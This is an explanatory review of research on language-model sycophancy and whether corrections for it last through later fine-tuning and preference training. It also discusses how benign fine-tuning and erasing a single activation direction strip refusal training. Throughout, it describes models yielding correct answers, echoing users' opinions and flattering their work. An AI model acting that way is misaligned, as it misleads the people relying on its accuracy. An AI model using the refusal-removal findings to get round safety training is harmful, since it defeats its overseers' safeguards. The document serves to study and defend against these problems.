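# Whether reductions in language-model sycophancy survive later fine-tuning and preference training

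## Sycophancy, post-training and what it means for a reduction to last

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with, defer to or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. A fairly small amount of extra training, sometimes a few hundred or a few thousand examples, can reduce it. But models are usually changed again after that training. A company may fine-tune the model for its own tasks, or the developer may run another round of training on human preferences. Either can alter the same weights that the correction changed. Determining whether the correction survives takes some care, because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours and the most common score for one of them combines two quantities.

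### Forms of sycophancy

The best-known form of sycophancy is giving way to the user on a question of fact. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly named China. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", without offering any evidence, it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions in the same kind of test. Researchers usually measure this behaviour by the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when the user objects without giving evidence.

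A sycophantic model may also echo the user's opinions. Asked whether government should be smaller, it says yes to a user who introduces herself as a lifelong conservative and no to a liberal user. The question has no correct answer, so testers count how often the model takes the user's side. A model can also flatter users or their work, for example by calling an ordinary poem remarkable after the user mentions having written it. Sharma and colleagues tested for something close to this by asking five assistants for feedback on the same text with and without a remark about the user's attachment to it. All five were warmer when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it.

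A model can show one kind of sycophancy and not another. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which measures yielding to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice. Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with open agreement on checkable claims and only 12 with open praise of the user's traits or work.

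There is also evidence of the separation in models' internal activations. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for each behaviour by taking a model's average activations when it showed the behaviour and subtracting the average when it did not. Adding multiples of the direction for agreement with false claims while the model answered made such agreement more common and left both praise and agreement with true claims nearly unchanged. The praise direction was close to perpendicular to the two agreement directions at every layer. Most of these tests used simple arithmetic and one-line facts, though the separation also held in untemplated conversations.

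Ordinary training can also reduce one form of sycophancy while increasing another. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each training stage. Between the first and last checkpoints, the rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 59.0% to 45.7%, while agreement with users' opinions rose from 72.1% to 93.5%. Evidence that a correction lasted therefore applies only to the form of sycophancy the researchers tested, which in most of the literature is yielding on facts.

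### The order of training

Most language models are trained in the same few stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and produces the base model. The later stages are called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example responses. Preference training then moves it towards responses rated higher by people or other models. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate preference model learns to score responses, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate preference model. It uses a frozen reference model as the baseline. Many recipes end with reinforcement learning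 on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers.

Corrections for sycophancy usually come at the end of this sequence. Yang and colleagues observe that most work on the problem tests and repairs finished models, and that much less examines the stages that produced them. Later training means any fine-tuning or preference training that follows the correction, so it usually starts after the ordinary pipeline has ended. If a developer made the correction earlier, such as straight after SFT, the rest of the developer's own pipeline would count as later training.

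Researchers often fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze the original weight matrix W and train only two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. This takes less compute and memory than training W itself, and it limits the update to a small number of directions in the weights.

Preference training by reinforcement learning usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution is from that of a frozen reference copy. The choice of copy should affect whether a reduction in sycophancy lasts, because a copy saved after the reduction pulls the model towards the less sycophantic behaviour, while one saved before it pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

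### A two-by-two design

Suppose a model scores 40% on a sycophancy test, 10% after it is trained to be less sycophantic, and 25% after further training. Half the correction could have been lost, or the further training might have raised the score of any model. To find out, an experimenter has to give the same further training, with the same data and settings, to a copy that never received the correction, and test both models before and after the further training on the same questions.

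Let S be the sycophancy score. Its first index indicates whether the model was corrected, and its second whether the model had later training. The numbers are invented.

| | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | S00 = 40% | S01 = 45% |
| Corrected | S10 = 10% | S11 = 25% |

Two ratios summarise the table. They are yardsticks defined here, and the studies discussed below do not report them under these names.

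Rebound = (S11 − S10) / (S00 − S10)

Retained effect = (S01 − S11) / (S00 − S10)

Rebound is the rise in the corrected model's score during later training, divided here by the size of the original reduction. The retained effect is the gap between the corrected and uncorrected models after both receive the same later training, divided by the gap before it. In the example, the rebound is 15/30, or 50%, and the retained effect is 20/30, or 67%. They add up to more than 100% because the later training also raised the uncorrected model's score by 5 points. In general, the retained effect equals 1 − rebound + (S01 − S00)/(S00 − S10), where the last term is the drift that later training would have caused anyway.

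The drift can mislead in the other direction. Let the uncorrected model fall from 40% to 12% during later training while the corrected model stays at 10%. Rebound is then zero, and anyone who followed only the corrected model would call the correction permanent. The retained effect is 7%. The later training did nearly all of the same work by itself, and the correction no longer makes much difference. (Both ratios also become unstable when the original reduction is small, since they divide by it.)

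Drift of this kind is common enough to worry about. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open lineages, each consisting of a base model and the versions trained from it. They wrote a verdict on a moral scenario into the assistant's side of the conversation, then measured how much more often the model dropped that verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion than when the user made a neutral remark. Between base and final model, this difference changed by a median of 11 percentage points, rising in some lineages and falling in others. None of these models had received a special correction for sycophancy, so the result is indirect evidence about durability, but it does show that S01 can differ from S00.

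The neutral remark is worth copying as a control. At the end of the first pretraining stage of OLMo-3 7B, another open model, the average probability of dropping the verdict was 46% even when the user had applied no pressure. A raw flip rate would have attributed all of that to sycophancy. Huang and Cai also found that models trained from the same base in different ways tend to give in on different questions, so two models with equal scores may have different weaknesses, which the four averages alone would not show.

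Even a complete table leaves open whether the correction took out the machinery behind the behaviour or only stopped it from showing.

### What an answer-change rate mixes together

A model abandons its answer when the pull of the user's claim outweighs the firmness with which the model held that answer. The flip rate depends on both. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, set out to measure them separately in 13 checkpoints from five lineages of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four multiple-choice datasets. They showed each question twice, once bare and once below a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read off the probability that the model gave to each letter. For questions that the model had answered correctly and a suggestion that named a wrong option, they computed:

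gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer), on the bare question

push = gap on the bare question − gap after the suggestion

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If a model's correct answer leads by 2 units on this scale (odds of about 7 to 1) and a suggestion has a push of 3, the model flips. If further training raises the lead to 6 (about 400 to 1) and leaves the push at 3, the model keeps its answer. The flip rate falls, even though the user's claim influences the model as much as before.

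Post-trained models flipped to the user's answer less often than their base models, mainly because their own answers started with larger leads. Post-training multiplied the lead by between 2 and 20, depending on the lineage and dataset, while accuracy changed little on three of the four datasets. The push from a plain "I think the answer is X" varied by at most a factor of two or three between a model's least and most firmly held answers. In three of the lineages, the user's opinion had a stronger effect after post-training than before, once the effect of merely mentioning the letter was subtracted.

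The results were quite different in conversation. When the user objected to an answer without giving a reason or an alternative, the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. They gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and 6% to 52% of the fifth they held most firmly. Models changed their answers more often when the user named an alternative. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is X" on 12% to 52% of questions when it appeared at the top of the prompt, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. Three versions of OLMo-2 changed every one of their firmest answers. Qwen2.5 Instruct changed only about a quarter of its firmest, so the weakness does not seem to be an inevitable product of post-training. The study used two-turn conversations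 and read only a single answer letter, so it does not show how models behave when they reason at length before replying.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) reached a similar diagnosis on a broader set of 56 models. On identical questions, instruction-tuned models flipped 16.3% of the time, compared with 23.3% for their base versions. Nearly all of the benefit came from larger leads. After adjusting for the wider spread of the tuned models' scores, the paper found no detectable difference in how far pressure moved the two groups. The benefit also varied by size. Tuning often failed to help models below about 7 billion parameters and sometimes made them considerably worse.

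None of these models had undergone a sycophancy correction, so this evidence is also indirect, but it suggests two ways to misread a durability experiment. Later training that makes a model surer of its answers could keep the flip rate low even as the push from the user's claim returns. Training against overconfidence could raise the flip rate without changing the push, which would look like a rebound in sycophancy. De Marez and colleagues raise a version of this second concern but did not test it. To avoid both errors, the experiment would need to report the push alongside the flip rate, at matched levels of firmness, for all four models in the table, and include a test in which the user objects after the model has answered.

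Most published work falls well short of this because researchers typically measure a reduction once, straight after the correction, which gives them S00 and S10 but nothing in the right-hand column. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) follows this pattern, training on pairs of questions with and without a user's stated preference for a wrong answer, then counting how often the model picks the suggested answer on a different question set. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), one comparison run tuned only the parts of a small model that a tracing method had linked to sycophancy, and sycophancy on a 100-question test fell from 0.24 to 0.03. With a different prompt, even without later training, the same tuning lowered it only from 0.27 to 0.19, a drop that chance could explain (p = 0.10).

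## How small datasets reduce sycophancy

A correction can lower a sycophancy score without teaching the model what its designers intended. The model might learn that a user's opinion has no bearing on whether a claim is true, or it might learn only how to answer one kind of prompt, and later training could affect the two differently. The experiments in this section show what later training would have to preserve, but their evidence on durability is indirect because none of them trained the corrected model on new tasks or preference data and then tested it again.

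### Separating the truth from the user's opinion

The best-known method comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They studied PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, the versions Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Instruction tuning had made models of every size more likely to repeat the user's opinion, the smallest by 26%. The researchers suspected that models could not learn from the instruction data how to distinguish a user's opinions from the user's instructions, so they added a short round of fine-tuning to teach the difference.

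The training data came from 17 public datasets for classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. Each item has a text and a label, which together make a true statement ("this text is positive sentiment") or, with "not" added, a false one. A fixed template then introduced the user as a linguistics professor, with a random name, age and university, who either agreed or disagreed with the statement, chosen at random. The model had to choose between "Agree" and "Disagree", and the target answer depended only on whether the statement was true.

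A constructed example pairs a true or false statement about a plainly negative review, "The soup arrived cold and the waiter sighed at us", with a user who agrees or disagrees with that statement.

| Statement about the review | User | Correct answer | Copying the user | Opposing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is negative (true) | agrees | Agree | right | wrong |
| It is negative (true) | disagrees | Agree | wrong | right |
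| It is not negative (false) | agrees | Disagree | wrong | right |
| It is not negative (false) | disagrees | Disagree | right | wrong |

A model can't do well on this data by copying the user's opinion, because that gives the right answer in only two of the four rows. The training loss is −log p(correct answer), so a model that uses only the user's opinion can do no better on average than log 2, or about 0.69, while a model that judges the review can get close to zero. Always contradicting the user also fails in half the rows, but only because the dataset includes users who are right. If it contained only the two middle rows, where the user is wrong, a model could get every answer right by contradicting people.

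The training works only if the model can judge whether the statement is true. Otherwise, the target answers are effectively random to it, and it may learn to answer at random whenever a user gives an opinion. Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model on 100,000 examples with the user's opinions removed, then excluded the examples it answered wrongly from its training data. The 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored close to perfectly on a later test after training on filtered data, but behaved erratically after training on unfiltered data.

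The researchers mixed five parts of this data with one part of ordinary instruction data, to keep the model from forgetting its earlier training, and fine-tuned for 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning on Google's chips of the time took about 20 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter model and six hours for the largest.

These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. On survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research, which have no correct answers, the share of answers matching the user's view fell by between 4.7% and 10.0%, depending on the model. The other test used 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the correction, all but the smallest model rejected these almost every time when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user endorsed them. Afterwards, the three larger models rejected nearly all of them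 whether or not the user endorsed them. The 8-billion-parameter model instead agreed with every wrong sum, possibly because it had passed the filter by guessing.

The correct answer in the sums test is always "Disagree", so the test cannot distinguish a model that checks the sum from one that has started disagreeing with everything. The researchers left out correct sums because the models could not reliably recognise them. General ability hardly changed, with scores on two broad benchmarks shifting by between −1.6% and +0.6%.

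In a side experiment, Wei and colleagues extended the fine-tuning to 2,000 steps. Performance on the sums was stable after about step 500, but sycophancy on the opinion questions fell for roughly the first 1,000 steps and then slowly began to rise again. Wei and colleagues suggest that the data is simple and does not need many steps to learn. The instruction data, still a sixth of the mixture, may instead have been restoring the sycophancy that instruction tuning had introduced, but no experiment separated the two explanations. Because the models continued on the same data, this was not later training in the sense used here, but it does show that one form of sycophancy can return while another stays low.

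### Tuning a few heads or neurons

Fine-tuning on synthetic data of this kind can change any weight in the model. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to change only the parts that make the model give way. They measured the flip rate after the objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and looked for the cause of the flips among the model's attention heads, the units that carry information from one position in the text to another.

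Their method for finding the heads, path patching, compares two nearly identical conversations. In one the user doubts the model's answer. In the other the user says "I do think that's right" and then asks the same question. The researchers copy a single head's output from the second conversation into the first, hold all the other heads at their original values, and see how much less the model favours an apology over standing firm:

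share = y(apology) / (y(apology) + y(standing firm))

effect of the head = (share after the swap − share before) / share before

Here y is the model's score for the first word of each reply. In Llama-2-13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, the strongest attention head changed the share by 5.1%, and only about 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. To check the result, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top heads with their averages from the friendlier conversations. As they replaced more heads, the rate of apologising fell from 100% to 18%.

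Pinpoint tuning then trains only those heads. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the researchers tuned the top 64 and froze the other heads, the embeddings and all the MLP layers (the blocks between attention layers, thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge). The training dialogues came from four question-answering datasets and showed the assistant either defending a correct answer or admitting that an answer was wrong. Training ran for 240 steps of 32 dialogues each, about 7,700 dialogues in total.

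| Llama-2-13B Chat | Flip rate | Apologised for a correct answer | School maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 81.1% | 99.9% | 33.9% |
| All weights tuned | 15.9% | 38.5% | 25.3% |
| Low-rank adapter | 20.3% | 30.0% | 37.9% |
| 64 random heads tuned | 26.0% | 39.9% | not reported |
| Top 64 heads tuned | 13.3% | 28.1% | 35.5% |

Tuning only the top heads gave the lowest flip rate and preserved the model's arithmetic, which got worse when the researchers tuned the whole model. Tuning 64 randomly chosen heads achieved about four fifths of the same reduction in flip rate, averaged over five draws. The heads identified by path patching are therefore a good place to make the correction, but far from the only one. Chen and colleagues also repeated the tracing after training and found that the five most influential heads had lost much of their effect, with one falling from 3.77%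 to 0.64%. This confirms that tuning changed those heads, but leaves open whether other parts of the model could take over their role.

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, applied the same idea to individual neurons in the MLP layers, which pinpoint tuning leaves frozen. They passed the activations of Google's Gemma-2 models through a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on those features to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies. They mapped the probe's weights back to neurons and selected the highest-scoring ones, about 3% of the total. During fine-tuning, they set every other neuron's gradient to zero so that only the selected neurons could change.

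Their dataset had 20,000 prompts, and they used about 1,200 of them to train the probe. For the fine-tuning, they paired prompts containing a false belief with answers that Gemini, a larger Google model, had given to the same questions without the false belief. For comparison, they also chose neurons using a probe trained on the raw activations, without the autoencoder. The two probes' largest weights were in quite different places, yet tuning either set of neurons moved the survey scores in the same directions. As with the random heads, it seems that a correction can be made in many different small sets of weights.

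### Matching the answer the model gives without the hint

Both approaches so far need someone to supply the right answers or example replies. *Consistency training* gets its targets from the model itself. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* describes a bias-augmented version, in which the researchers ask the model a plain question and save its answer. They then add a hint, such as the user saying they like option A, and fine-tune the model to give its saved answer to the hinted question. One pass through the data is enough. The method doesn't check whether the saved answer is correct, so it can also teach a model to keep giving wrong answers.

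A second version works on the activations. It penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the hinted prompt and the original model's activations on the plain one, averaged over layers and over the final stretch of text that the two prompts share:

loss = average of ‖h(hinted prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the frozen original. Before training with this method, the researchers tested the idea by copying the plain-prompt activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed hinted questions. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

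Training reduced sycophancy less than pasting did, but its gains were fairly steady. Across four open Gemma models, the answer-matching version raised the rate at which models avoided the suggested answer by 10 to 13 percentage points, for example from 67.8% to 79.5% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86.0% to 89.2%. Accuracy on plain questions stayed about the same or rose slightly, except in Gemini, where it fell by about a point. The activation version did about as well on the Gemma models but barely changed Gemini's rate.

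The training targets have to be fresh, meaning that they come from the model being trained and not from an older one. If a model answers B without a hint and A with one, training it on its own unhinted answer mostly changes how it responds to the hint. Fine-tuning it on another model's answers also teaches it that model's errors and style. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, lowered its accuracy on plain questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it avoided the suggested wrong answer less often than before any training (81.4%). An old dataset can also preserve a style of response that the developer has since abandoned.

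It is still unclear when answers become too old to use. In the same paper's experiments on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), answers from the previous model generation did not consistently do worse than fresh ones, though they slightly reduced general accuracy.

Answer-matching and activation-matching reach similar sycophancy scores through different internal changes. During answer-matching on Gemma 3 4B, the activations for hinted and plain prompts moved further apart, while activation-matching brought them closer together but barely improved the fit to the saved answers. There is therefore no reason to assume that later training would affect two corrected models in the same way just because their scores are similar.

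### How far the gains reach

The reductions can be very small on harder material. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false theorems and asked models for proofs. They counted a response as sycophantic if it "proved" the false statement. To see whether training would help, they collected more than 30,000 responses from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and kept the 13,000 that either exposed a false statement and restored the true one or properly attempted a valid problem. The final training set, drawn from these, was 90% false statements and 10% valid problems.

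Sycophancy fell from 55.6% to 51.0%, a difference of about 23 problems on a benchmark of 504. Chance could account for a good part of that drop. The model also solved more of the unaltered problems, up from 33.4% to 37.9%.

The number of samples was not obviously the problem, since other corrections had much larger effects with fewer samples. A more likely reason is that the model often could not tell that the statement was false. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B accepted 67.0% of the false theorems whose true versions it had failed to prove, and 43.8% of those whose true versions it had proved. Wei and colleagues had filtered items of the first kind out of their training data, but users' questions can't be filtered this way. Training a model to disregard the user's opinion helps only when the model can judge the claim correctly itself, and even then it may not apply what it learned, as the 43.8%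 indicates.

A correction for one form of sycophancy may also do little to reduce another. Chen and colleagues used pinpoint tuning to train a Llama model to stand by its answers to factual questions. On the survey questions about language research, philosophy and politics, the tuned model still sided with the user's opinion 81.3% of the time, compared with 83.5% before. This agrees with evidence from Vennemeyer and colleagues that models represent different kinds of sycophancy separately.

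O'Brien and colleagues used the same surveys and reran the synthetic data and pinpoint tuning methods on the Gemma models for comparison. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured the user's view. A model that ignored the user or guessed would score about 50%.

| Model and correction | Language research | Philosophy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, uncorrected | 91.3 | 90.4 | 50.2 |
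| Synthetic data | 49.3 | 79.7 | 49.1 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 89.8 | 90.4 | 50.1 |
| Selected neurons | 50.0 | 50.2 | 79.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, uncorrected | 98.6 | 98.7 | 74.2 |
| Synthetic data | 98.6 | 98.7 | 74.6 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 98.7 | 99.3 | 74.0 |
| Selected neurons | 83.4 | 60.8 | 86.1 |

Neuron tuning lowered two of the three scores but raised the politics score, by 29 points in the smaller model. The paper nonetheless lists politics among its improvements. Both neuron-tuned models also did slightly worse on a separate test of agreement with delusional statements.

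The synthetic-data results suggest that the training teaches a habit tied to its template. In the smaller model, the correction eliminated the effect on the language-research questions, whose wording closely resembles the training template, but lowered the philosophy score by only about 11 points. Wei and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern in their own models, where sycophancy fell most on the tests that most resembled the training prompts. In the larger Gemma model, the synthetic data changed nothing. This could reflect a poor choice of settings in the rerun, so it is weak evidence against the method, but it shows that the method does not transfer automatically.

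The comparison in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* suggests the opposite. The paper's method rewards a model for answers that turn out more common than its other sampled responses predicted, a scoring rule known as the Bayesian Truth Serum. The researchers also applied pinpoint tuning and a synthetic-data correction to SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, using the same 1,600 examples. These consisted of 800 true-or-false questions, each with and without a statement of the user's opinion. They tested with the training prompt and with a second prompt that also asked the model to predict what percentage of people would answer "true". The score is the share of answers that change when the user's opinion is added.

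In this experiment, pinpoint tuning kept only about 8 points of its 21-point reduction when the prompt changed. Synthetic data kept its full reduction, cutting the sycophancy score from 24% to 1% under the training prompt and from 27% to 2% under the new one. It also raised accuracy despite the user's statement by 22 points under both prompts.

Under the new prompt, the pinpoint-tuned model's accuracy fell by 12 points when the user stated an opinion and by 15 when the user did not, so a return of sycophancy alone does not explain the drop. Part of it may be due to formatting, because the study counts unreadable answers as errors. The experiment is also small, with one training run per method and no statistical test comparing the two methods. The synthetic data held up under the new prompt, but the questions came from the same collection as the training items, so the experiment did not test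 it on new subject matter.

### What each correction predicts about later training

If synthetic data has taught a model the general rule that a user's opinion does not make a claim true, fine-tuning on unrelated tasks should preserve most of the reduction in sycophancy, because nothing in those tasks contradicts the rule. Preference data that favours agreeable answers would contradict it, so training on that data should make sycophancy return across many different wordings. The SmolLM3 result somewhat supports this reading, while the template effects in Gemma count against it.

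Consistency training allows a sharper test of the same idea because it trains the model on answers it gave at the time of the correction, and later training may change those answers. If the model has learned to disregard hints, it should stick to its new answers just as firmly. If it has only learned to repeat particular answers, its resistance to hints should fade as those answers change.

Pinpoint tuning changes only a few dozen attention heads, so whether its effect survives should depend on how much later training changes those heads. An adapter attached to the attention layers could alter them directly, while one confined to the MLP layers would leave them unchanged. Even then, the effect may not survive, because if tuning 64 random heads can produce most of the reduction in sycophancy, tuning other heads can perhaps reverse it. Repeating the path patching after later training would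 show whether the original heads had regained their influence or other heads now produced the sycophancy.

If a model has learned to avoid sycophancy only with a particular prompt template, changing the template can bring the sycophancy back before any further training. A company that fine-tunes a corrected model usually uses its own system prompt and answer format, so the template and the weights change together. If sycophancy then rises, the new template alone could be responsible. To find out, the company would need to test the corrected model with the new template before fine-tuning it, and measure any rebound from that score.

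## Why refusal training is easily undone, and whether the explanation fits sycophancy

Few researchers have trained a model further after reducing its sycophancy, but many have done so after safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Further training easily weakens refusals, sometimes by accident. Whether we should expect it to weaken a sycophancy correction as easily depends on why refusals are fragile. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, and each only partly fits sycophancy. The evidence is indirect because none of the experiments discussed here corrected a model's sycophancy and then trained it on something else.

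### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They took two models that already refused nearly all harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B Chat, and fine-tuned them on harmless data. The data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and, for the Llama model only, LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images. Each model made a single pass through the data.

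Before and after the fine-tuning, the researchers gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of responses that scored 5.

| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
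| Llama-2-7B Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

(The same model starts from slightly different rates because each dataset had its own system prompt.)

The models still refused some harmful requests, and even in the worst case, about two thirds of responses scored below the maximum for harmfulness. Mixing either 250 or 1,000 refusal examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to between 20% and 22%, still well above the original 5.5%. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it. Their experiments did not distinguish between these explanations.

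Somewhat newer models show the same effect. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples drawn at random from Dolly. Harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen and from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama. When they instead chose examples with moderate gradients (the gradient determines how training on an example changes each weight), the rates rose only to 5.8% and 4.9%.

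These comparisons do not include a copy of the model that never had safety training, so they show how far refusal fell but not how much of the safety training's effect was retained.

### A change in the opening words

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, put the argument in terms of probabilities:

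p(harmful response) = p(its first token) × p(the rest, given the first token)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful response close to zero just by making the model unlikely to begin one. The model is then still quite likely to continue a harmful response once one has begun, so later training can undo the refusal training just by making the model more likely to begin one.

Refusals do have very regular openings. On a set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the base model how to continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed largely by getting it to start one. The base and chat models,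 compared token by token on harmful responses, differed most in the first few positions.

The training data helps explain this. People don't write example refusals that begin with harmful advice and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins with harmful advice, so it can't learn from the reward how to recover when it does.

The most direct evidence on durability comes from an experiment that penalised changes to the first five tokens of the response during later fine-tuning and placed almost no constraint on the rest. After ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the Llama model's harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, it rose to only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. On a database-query task, it was 15.4% without the penalty and 3.2% with it. Not every model is this fragile. Gemma-1.1-7B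 had a similar starting rate and barely changed under ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks.

Safety training also doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100 of the response.

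A model can safely give the same refusal to thousands of harmful requests, but disagreement with a user has no comparable standard opening, because whether the model should say "yes" or "no" depends on whether the user is right. In the synthetic data of Wei and colleagues, the target answer is a single word, so all the training acts on the start of the response. But the right word depends on whether the claim is true, so the model has to base the answer on its own assessment of the claim, which depends on its knowledge.

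The account better fits the form of sycophancy in which models give way to a bare objection, because they often start by apologising. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Llama-2-13B Chat did so for nearly every correct answer. A correction could lower that rate by making the model less likely to open with an apology, without changing what it says after one. A tester could check this by starting the corrected model's reply with an apology and seeing whether the model still defends its answer.

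### One direction or several

Another explanation concerns the model's internal activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations on harmful requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones. In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, this gave a direction that controlled refusal. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers erased this direction, and refused harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga, when they added it.

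If refusal depends so heavily on one direction, a small change to the weights could disturb it, and fine-tuning on an unrelated task might do so by chance. The claim about unrelated fine-tuning is an inference, because Arditi and colleagues changed the direction deliberately. Their work shows that refusal is easy to switch off, but not whether harmless fine-tuning weakens it in the same way.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the later findings that complicate this explanation. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that recognising harm and refusing are separable, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

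Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of dangerous requests, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

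Sycophancy differs in this respect. When Vennemeyer and colleagues pushed Qwen3-30B towards agreeing with false claims, the rate of that agreement changed by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while praise and agreement with true claims moved by no more than about 1 point on average. Pushing on praise in Llama-3.1-8B was less selective, with a 38.8-point change in praise and a side effect of 7.9 points. When they erased the directions for one behaviour from the activations, a simple score could no longer detect that behaviour in the later layers but could still detect the others.

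Agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones have nearly the same direction in the early layers, where their cosine similarity was about 0.99, but by layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07. Later training that mainly altered the early layers might therefore make a model more agreeable in general, while a change in the middle layers could restore only its agreement with false claims. All of this evidence concerns linear directions, and the behaviours may share other mechanisms that such methods miss.

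Whether factual and opinion sycophancy are separate seems to depend on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) used two-turn conversations in which the user pushed back. In the factual set, the assistant had corrected a false claim and could hold firm or accept the claim. In the opinion set, it had taken a neutral position and could keep it or adopt the user's view. They trained linear probes to recognise sycophantic replies in one set and tested each probe on both sets. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing gives 0.50.

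| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

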